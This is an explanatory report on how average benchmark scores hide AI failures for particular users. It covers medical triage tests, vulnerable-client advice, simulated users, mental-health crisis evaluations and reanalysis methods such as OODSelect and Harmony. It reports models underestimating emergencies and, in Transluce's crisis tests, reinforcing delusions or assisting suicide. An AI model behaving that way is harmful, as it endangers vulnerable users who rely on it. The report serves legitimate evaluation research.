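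But the 52% is an average of only two scenarios. In one, a man's asthma attack is getting worse despite repeated use of his inhaler. In the other, a patient with type 1 diabetes has early ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma (88%) and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis (16%). It made no such errors in 128 responses about four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooled across all six scenarios, the failure rate would have been 17%.

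The 64 responses cover only two dangerous scenarios, one that the system failed repeatedly and another that it failed sometimes, so they are not 64 independent tests of how it handles emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but struggles when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to progress. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The explanation is plausible, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

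ChatGPT Health made fewer urgency errors on home-care cases when it was given test results and examination findings, but not on emergencies. The share of home-care cases it treated as more urgent than they were fell from 95% to 34%. The share of emergencies it treated as less urgent than they were rose from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a scenario about a man who had thought of taking an overdose, all 16 responses displayed a banner with a crisis helpline when the message gave only his symptoms and history. None did when the message also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

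Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. A person using the product could answer its questions, and might get advice such as "go to hospital now if your inhaler stops working". The researchers tested five other models and concluded that the format caused the failures.

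The format cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health got the strokes and the other classic emergencies right under the same rules. It could still matter more for asthma, where one or two questions might reveal how fast the patient is getting worse. Models in CLIMB did worse when they had to ask questions than when they had a complete record, but that doesn't show whether asking questions would have helped ChatGPT Health, which had only a short message.

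Later models appear to do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of three such models on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each.

| Model | Not urgent enough, all cases | Not urgent enough, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% |

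The high-risk rate is about 1.7 times the overall rate for each model. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because advice for a patient who only needs to rest at home can't be less urgent than it should be. High-risk patients made up a third of the cases. Each high-risk figure comes from only 50 responses, so the 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 is four responses.

### The same illness in a messier account

A patient's account can also make a case harder without changing the illness. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, June 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases written by senior clinicians. Each case had a clean version and a version altered in one of six ways, with 40 cases for each: adding irrelevant detail, using everyday language, having the patient contradict the test results, adding emotional language, telling events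 out of order, or changing details about the patient, such as sex or age, but not the case itself.

The models scored similarly on the clean versions. They identified between 92.5% and 95% of the important facts, and five of the seven judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 cases. The table shows how often each model reversed a correct judgment when it read the altered version.

| Model | Reversed after everyday language | Reversed after a contradiction |
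|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen-Int4 (compressed) | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B with extra medical training | 29% | 50% |

In one contradictory case, blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol but the patient insists he does not drink. GPT-5 made the right diagnosis without the denial but dropped it when the denial was included. The small model became less stable after extra training on medical text, which its developers presumably expected to help.

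Shen and colleagues' most striking figure is less reliable. They combined the share of facts a model found, the share of its stated facts that were correct, and the length of its answer into one index. With irrelevant detail added, the index ranged from 0.64 to 4.98 across models that had looked equal on other measures, a nearly eightfold difference. But the index already differed on clean cases, where GPT-5 scored about 5.1 and the compressed model 2.67. The irrelevant detail widened the gap between those two from about twofold to nearly fivefold, so it caused only part of the difference. The formula as printed also cannot produce a value above 1 for an answer of ten words or more, so the researchers must have rescaled the results.

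They also argue that the compressed model was stable only because it took in too little information for its answers to change. A low reversal rate can mislead, since a model that ignores the patient will never change its answer. But in the urgency test, the compressed model was right in 39 of 40 clean cases and reversed only one of those judgments, so it must have taken in enough information to answer correctly.

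The contradiction results are easier to interpret, but the samples are small. GPT-5's 27% represents reversals on nine of 33 correct answers. The clinicians who wrote the cases all worked at one institution, an AI judge scored the answers, and newer models have replaced most of the seven tested.

Emotional language had opposite effects on different models. Phrases such as "I am absolutely terrified" lowered GPT-5's index by 39% but raised DeepSeek's by 25% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. The average change across the three models is an increase of about 9%, which would suggest that a frightened patient gets slightly better help.

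## AI tests that vary the user

Advice that is safe for one person can be risky for another who asks the same question. A strict plan for repaying credit card debt poses little danger to someone with savings, but it could harm someone who already skips meals to make the payments. Some researchers have tested for this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the user, the style of the message, or both. Others have replaced scripted users with real people.

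### Rating the same advice with and without knowledge of the user

Kempermann and colleagues began their study of personal advice by collecting 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance. They used AI models to turn the requests for advice into general questions that anyone might ask, and kept 48, six for each of eight themes such as managing debt.

To create the users, the researchers recruited Americans with a postgraduate degree who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account income, debt, isolation, chronic illness and access to help. They recorded 14 facts about each client. Highly vulnerable clients had problems in several of these areas, which makes many of them complex users. The researchers chose three clients at each level for every theme, for a total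 of 72.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without knowing anything about the clients. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. A score of 5 means safe, 4 moderately safe and 3 somewhat unsafe.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Rating for the client |
|---|---|---|
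| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium, health | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

An average would hide most of this drop. If 80% of a health service's users had low vulnerability (where the rating is 5), 15% had medium and 5% had high, the average rating would be 4.75, which rounds to "safe".

Both ratings apply to the same answers, so the drop comes entirely from what the judge knew. A 3 means the advice would be somewhat unsafe for that client to follow. The model did not know the client's circumstances, so a 3 does not mean it ignored them. It could have done better only by asking about them or by giving advice cautious enough for everyone.

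In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five of the client's facts to the question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. One version ordered the facts by how relevant professionals considered them, and the other by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to mention them, in a survey of 100 people per theme. The order made no significant difference, but the comparison was weak because the two lists were so similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. This overlap is encouraging, though people may mention less in a real conversation than they say they would.

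The main weakness of both experiments is the judge, o3. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare its ratings with those of human experts, and it may mark advice down whenever a profile mentions poverty or illness, even if the advice suits the client. Because o3 rated all the advice, any bias it had would appear across all three models and both subjects, so the consistent pattern that the researchers point out does not rule bias out. Researchers could test for this by having o3 rate advice that a professional had written for each client.

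### Changing how the message is written

A message can reveal something about its writer even if it contains no personal facts. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) studies this using 800 clinical texts, including altered versions of patients' messages. A small AI model, Llama-3-8B, swapped the patient's gender, made the patient sound less sure, or made the language more colourful. The dataset excludes cases in which gender plainly matters, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. In the remaining cases, swapping the gender should rarely change the right advice, so a consistent change in a model's answers suggests bias.

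Changes of style are harder to interpret. A patient who writes "I think I may have had some chest pain" tells the doctor less than one who writes "I had chest pain", so a doctor might reasonably respond differently. The model that rewrites the message might also accidentally drop a symptom.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) can help with both problems because it had clinicians and five AI models judge altered messages. The alterations removed the patient's gender or changed the tone, and drew on work by Gourabathina and colleagues (2025). Suppose that after such a change, a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and the clinicians' accuracy falls from 85% to 77%. About eight points of the model's ten-point drop then probably reflect something the message lost, and only two reflect a weakness of the model. Without the clinicians' results, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the model.

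One of the five models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Research from 2024 that found models gave weaker answers to less educated and non-native users also tested models that developers have since replaced. The newer test by Shen and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because everyday wording rarely changed the large models' correct judgments. But everyday wording differs from the mistakes people make in a second language, so this result does not show that newer models serve non-native speakers as well as native speakers.

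### Members of the public using a model

In these experiments, researchers or AI models wrote the final messages. For the University of Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to write their own.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants read one or two scenarios, imagined that they were the patient, and said what they would do and which conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search.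 Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and judged the urgency correctly in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and judged the urgency correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at judging urgency, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

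The conversations show where the information was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants often didn't give the models all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation, about six points either way, are too wide to establish a new ranking.

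The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than they would have by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

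Some of the mistakes clearly came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the model's users gave a correct answer for that scenario.

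Bean and colleagues chose participants to resemble the UK adult population and mainly compared models alone with people in general. Their study is strong evidence of a gap between test scores and ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether that gap is wider for atypical users, such as people with poor English, little education or several illnesses. The scenarios also avoided rare conditions, and the participants were not ill or frightened, which might have affected what they wrote. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers did not know whether better models would narrow the gap or only raise the scores of models working alone.

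### Simulated users in place of real ones

Real participants are expensive, so developers often have an AI model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this substitute on the same ten scenarios, giving the simulated patients the same instructions and models to consult. They ran ten conversations for each pairing of model and scenario.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate of real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings, either all ten simulated patients judged the urgency correctly or none did, whereas ten real people given the same scenario would describe it differently and disagree about the answer. This uniformity is a serious flaw in a test meant to include atypical users.

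For urgency, the simulator only weakly identified the scenarios that real people find difficult. Its scores for naming conditions had no relation to those of real people.

### How many users show signs of a mental health crisis

People in a mental health crisis make up a tiny share of chatbot users, so their results barely affect an average over all users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of three problems, and gave results from separate tests of an updated version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. The third column of the table applies the 2025 shares to one billion users.

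| Signs in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per billion users | Acceptable answers, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent | 0.15% | 1,500,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500,000 | 50% | 97% |

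If ChatGPT failed everyone in the second row and served everyone else well, it would still succeed with 99.85% of its users. Bentley (2026) puts the second-row group at about 1.2 million people, which corresponds to 800 million weekly users. The group could have grown by 300,000 people since then even if its share of users stayed the same.

The shares are uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a problem is rare, even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would add 500,000 people per billion users, a third of the figure for suicidal plans. But the estimate for suicidal plans counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at their intentions. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

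The percentages in the last two columns can't be multiplied by the number of people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. The updated model's 9% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it fails 135,000 of the 1.5 million suicidal users each week. The percentages also measure how often an automated grader judged that the model followed OpenAI's own rules for a good answer. The improvement is more convincing because clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm.

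### MentalHealthBench and tests of subtler cases

OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it in September 2026. The company said earlier tests had mostly covered emergencies, whereas people also ask chatbots about stress, relationships and how to support someone they love. The benchmark contains 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria for scoring the answers. Under 39% of the criteria, models lose points for harmful or unhelpful content.

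Wider coverage makes the average harder to interpret. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a news brief written by an AI model, describes the benchmark's conversations as synthetic and ranging from everyday concerns to emergencies. A model could improve its average by giving better advice about work stress while becoming worse in emergencies, so a buyer needs separate scores for everyday concerns and emergencies.

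The wording of the criteria also affects scores slightly. Some penalties apply if an answer makes at least one of several listed mistakes. When Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items, one of their two AI graders scored all four models 0.45 to 1.42 points higher. An answer that made one listed mistake now lost only part of the points. The ranking of the models did not change.

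Six major models generally responded better to explicit suicide risk than to subtler signs in tests by the company Mpathic, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. It also tested conversations in which signs of an eating disorder appeared as talk of dieting, discipline or fitness. Models and test designers can easily miss a person who hides a disorder behind fitness goals.

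*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at recognising distress but often failed to refer users to sources of help.

Transluce, a research organisation, published the broadest independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models, then had automated judges score 14 kinds of behaviour that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

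The newest models were much safer than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping with a story whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

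These percentages come from tests with invented users, many of whom Transluce designed to be difficult, so they do not measure how often the models fail real people. The range from 2% to 36% still means that one average for "the newest models" would be a poor guide for anyone choosing between them.

### Separating the model's errors from the judge's and the simulator's

A poor score in one of these tests may reflect a bad answer, a mistaken judge or an unrealistic user. Using several judges can reveal the quirks of one. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from OpenAI's general health benchmark, HealthBench. Three AI judges from different companies scored the answers, and the leading models were too close to separate statistically. If three such judges agree that a model does badly, the preferences of one company's judge are unlikely to explain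 the result. But all three could still miss the same safety problems, since AI judges sometimes overlook ones that clinicians notice.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in simulated conversations with users of different backgrounds. The models' ranking changed with the user's age. Human experts checked the AI judge, and a majority of them agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

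That rate is an average, and a judge that is less accurate for one age group could produce different scores for equally good answers. Suppose a model gives only good answers to both older and younger users, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of the answers to older users and 15% of those to younger ones. The model would then score 95% for older users and 85% for younger ones. Researchers can rule this out only by checking the judge against experts separately for each age group.

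Expert judgment is an imperfect standard. When OpenAI's clinicians assessed whether answers about mental health were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. When clinicians disagree about an answer, a low score may reflect one clinician's opinion about good care more than a failing of the model.

Test designers can avoid some errors by the simulated user by giving every model the same fixed conversation and scoring its next reply, as MentalHealthBench does. Differences between models' scores then cannot come from a simulated user who behaved differently with each one. But a fixed conversation cannot show what happens after the reply, when a real user might withdraw, argue or reveal more. OpenAI now uses both approaches. Its safety report on two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has one section on MentalHealthBench and another on conversations with simulated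 users designed to be difficult.

Transluce tested each model with the same simulated users, which makes comparisons between models more reliable than any one model's percentages. If the simulator exaggerates every user's delusions, it will probably make all the models look worse. Transluce also used anonymised data about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make the simulated users more realistic.

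A simulator that writes realistic messages may still not produce realistic results. Bean and colleagues could measure their simulator's errors because they had real people's results for the same scenarios. To study people in crisis, researchers must rely largely on records of real conversations, because they cannot safely assign such people to a chatbot that may harm them. Those records show what people wrote, but seldom what happened to them afterwards.

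## Reanalyses of existing AI benchmark results

Researchers can examine which questions each model gets wrong on an existing benchmark, which sometimes lets them study the failures behind an average without new cases or users. This can reveal weaknesses that the benchmark's designers never thought to test.

### Different cases under one label

An early example comes from medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing would get 0.5.)

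A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the radiologist labelled the test cases by hand, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

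Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several kinds of case that the data doesn't distinguish, and the model fails on one of them. A hospital could not have found the problem by scoring each recorded subgroup, because nobody had recorded the drains.

### Why a better average usually means a better model

Despite such failures, there is good evidence that a model with a higher average on familiar data usually does better on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from a different source, such as new photographs or cameras in other places.

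The models were usually less accurate on the new data, but their ranking by accuracy stayed almost the same. On several pairs of datasets, accuracy on familiar data explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data, after a standard adjustment to the scale. The pattern held for old and new types of model, and across different training set sizes and lengths of training.

The pattern held even for a worst-group score. In a test on satellite images from later years, Miller and colleagues measured each model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. Accuracy on familiar images still explained about 98% of the variation in this score. A buyer who chose the model with the best average would also have chosen well for the worst-served region.

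Language models show a similar but weaker pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks on different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that using scores on other benchmarks to order pairs of newer systems gave the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

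Rankings can also carry over between languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on translated versions of the MMLU exam and on tests written in the local language. For one local test each in Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian, the top five models were the same as on the translated MMLU, and the overall rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.89. But the correlation was only 0.51 for a test of facts specific to Sweden. Choosing the highest-ranked model may therefore help someone in Stockholm less with a question about a local matter than with one about chemistry.

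These correlations partly reflect progress over time. Models from 2025 beat those from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks that include both will agree with each other. Buyers usually choose between models of the same generation, which are harder to tell apart. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single general factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. On a similar set of four benchmarks, a single factor explained only 64% of the variation among models released from September 2024 onward. That group contained just four models, so the evidence for a decline is weak.

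Some benchmarks also predict practical performance poorly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models' rankings on a test of common sense typically differed by six or seven places from their rankings on other tasks. Miller and colleagues found an exception in breast cancer images, where models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

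Even a perfect correlation shows only that the models rank in the same order on both scores. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower for patients with several illnesses, the model with the best average would also be the best for those patients, but it might not be good enough for them to use.

### Searching for cases that reverse the ranking

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that the correlation can itself be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that looks for cases on which generally better models do worse. It has five steps:

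1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on data from one setting, such as X-rays from one group of hospitals.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on other cases from that setting.
3. Run all the models on cases from a new setting and record which cases each model gets right.
4. Search for a subset of the new cases, of a chosen size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in step 2. The program gives every case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights little by little to lower the correlation.
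5. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues counted the relation as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The table shows the largest reversed subset they found in each dataset.

| Task | Cases from the new setting | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
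| Tumour images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation for the chest X-rays was 0.86 across all the new cases but −0.60 in the subset. An invented example with two models shows how a better model can do worse on three quarters of the cases and still have the higher average.

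| Correct answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75 X-rays in the subset | 56 | 60 |
| 25 other X-rays | 24 | 10 |
| All 100 X-rays | 80 | 70 |

Model A is slightly worse on most of the X-rays but so much better on the rest that it wins by ten points overall.

### Whether the reversed subsets mean anything

Anyone who already knows the answers can make a weaker model look better than a stronger one by picking cases that only the weaker model got right. OODSelect also uses the answers to choose its cases, so its subsets might just be a product of the search.

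Salaudeen and colleagues give good evidence that the subsets are not due to chance. The reversal also appeared in models not used in the search, including, for the chest X-rays, models with a different type of architecture. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply collected the hardest cases.

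It is harder to show that the subsets correspond to recognisable groups. In the chest X-ray data, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new cases. The difference is statistically clear, but too small for a doctor to identify which patients belong to the subset. Most of the other datasets lack the case information needed for this kind of check.

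The researchers also asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the results were inconsistent. One description for the everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues add that a model may rely on visual features that people can't see, in which case no description would help.

The reversal could also have a less worrying cause. If two hospitals label the same kind of X-ray differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's rules well will match the second hospital's labels less often, and will seem to fail there even if its readings are reasonable. The check on the hardest cases addresses random labelling errors but not a consistent difference like this.

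Public accounts of the study have sometimes overstated its results. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT news article, one of the researchers warns that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A negative correlation shows only that models with higher accuracy in the first setting tended to have lower accuracy on the subset. With a correlation of −0.3, accuracy in the first setting explains 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, so the best model overall might be only slightly below average there.

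The reversal also did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove such models are robust, since their training data may have included the test images, or both settings may have been equally unfamiliar to them. But today's chatbots also learn from broad data, so the study is weaker evidence about them than about a classifier trained on a few hospitals' X-rays. The preprint says the usual positive correlation is often a product of averaging, while the conference version says it "can be", which fits the evidence better.

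### Measuring how even a model's scores are

OODSelect needs a large collection of models. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, whose biology test appeared at the start, instead proposed Harmony, a measure that describes one model on one benchmark. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value is meant to indicate that the average fairly represents the whole benchmark.

The method first sorts the questions into k groups, putting two questions together if the model spreads its predictions over possible answers in a similar way. As before, wᵢ is a group's share of the questions, sᵢ is the model's score on it and S is the overall score. The next step measures how close each group's score is to the average:

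Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − S) / b)²)

K is 1 for a group that scores exactly the average and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The number b controls how fast it falls, and it is larger when the groups' scores are more spread out. (It is 1.48 times the median distance between the groups' scores and their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points.) Each group then gets a weight that combines its size and its closeness:

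pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony measures how evenly these weights are distributed:

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It is 1 if all the groups have the same weight and close to 0 if one group has nearly all the weight. The table shows the formula's results for the two invented models from the first section, and then for the same scores on a test with two equal-sized groups.

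| Group shares | Model | Scores in the two groups | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | A | 97% and 40% | 0.08 |
| 95% and 5% | B | 93% and 93% | 0.29 |
| 50% and 50% | A | 97% and 40% | 1.00 |
| 50% and 50% | B | 93% and 93% | 1.00 |

On the original test, Harmony correctly rates Model B as more even than Model A. But Model B still gets only 0.29, although it serves both groups equally well, because Harmony is also lower when the groups differ in size. A low value can therefore mean that the model performs unevenly, that the benchmark's groups differ in size, or both.

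On the second test, Model A gets a perfect Harmony score of 1.00 despite a 57-point gap between the two groups, because the average of two equally sized groups is always the same distance from both. With more groups, Harmony does respond to uneven scores, but b grows with the spread, so doubling every group's distance from the average usually leaves Harmony unchanged. Harmony therefore can't replace the groups' actual scores.

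Harmony seems more useful for checking benchmarks than for finding failures. Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a science test also meant to cover physics, chemistry and geography. Removing questions that were too similar to others changed accuracy significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but had little effect on those with high Harmony. Larger models scored more evenly (higher Harmony) in the Gemma and OLMo families but less evenly in Qwen and Llama.

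### Searching for weak concepts

Harmony gives a single number, so it doesn't show what a model is bad at. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) look for weak areas automatically, without predefined topics. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. Another AI system gives each pattern a short label, such as "Historical date and time period formatting", and the researchers treat each labelled pattern as a concept.

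The model's score on a concept is its average over all the questions in a benchmark, with more weight for questions in which the concept is more active:

concept score = (m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here m is the model's score on a question and a is the concept's activity in that question. Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong, and activities of 0.2 and 0 in two questions it gets right. The concept score is 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%, although the model got 67% of the questions right. The researchers then average each concept's score over several benchmarks.

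One reanalysis tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using ten benchmarks and more than 45,000 concepts. The weakest concepts included politely refusing inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. Others, such as dates and palindromes, matched weaknesses researchers already knew about, which suggests the method finds real problems. The scores barely changed across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random fifth of the questions.

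The same method can find concepts that a benchmark doesn't test. It found 314 that were missing from all ten benchmarks, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". This gap matters for complex users such as the woman who asked which painkiller to buy. She needs an assistant that will ask about her kidneys, and a high average on these benchmarks would not show whether the model does that.

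Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly only because it tends to appear in hard questions, which may also be true of the multisystem cases in HealthBench Professional. The method also can't find weaknesses on concepts missing from the autoencoder. And with so many concepts, some will look weak by chance, just as Libras and Geminis in the aspirin trial appeared not to benefit from treatment.

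The labels need checking too. One weak concept was about adjusting image contrast, even though the model handles only text. It turned out to be active in questions containing photo-editing scripts and tutorials.

### Models with similar scores and different mistakes

Two models with the same average score can fail different people. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions. Among the best models (above 60% accuracy), the range was 16% to 38%.

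If two models each got 70% of the questions right and their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of the questions. The best models mostly disagreed less than that, so they probably share many mistakes. A second model may therefore be less useful for checking the first than its score suggests.

Yang and Wang use a simulation to show why it matters where mistakes occur. In the simulation, AI systems search medical notes for bad reactions to a new antibiotic, and the drug's true effect on the risk of a reaction is 1.0 on their scale.

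| Mistakes in the notes | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the new drug and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the new drug and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate systems have almost identical accuracy, but both give worse estimates than the one that makes random mistakes. One makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the other makes it look more dangerous.

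Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools. The estimated benefit of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people graded the essays. In a second study, of Russian television news, changing the model sometimes reversed the conclusion.

### Losses behind a higher average

Companies face a related problem when a developer replaces a model. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured what changed in the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 900 questions from SuperGPQA (advanced knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following exact instructions).

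A model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so Xu and Wu asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points between the old and new models and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two models, the same test typically found no changes, so the changes below are very unlikely to be noise.

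| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
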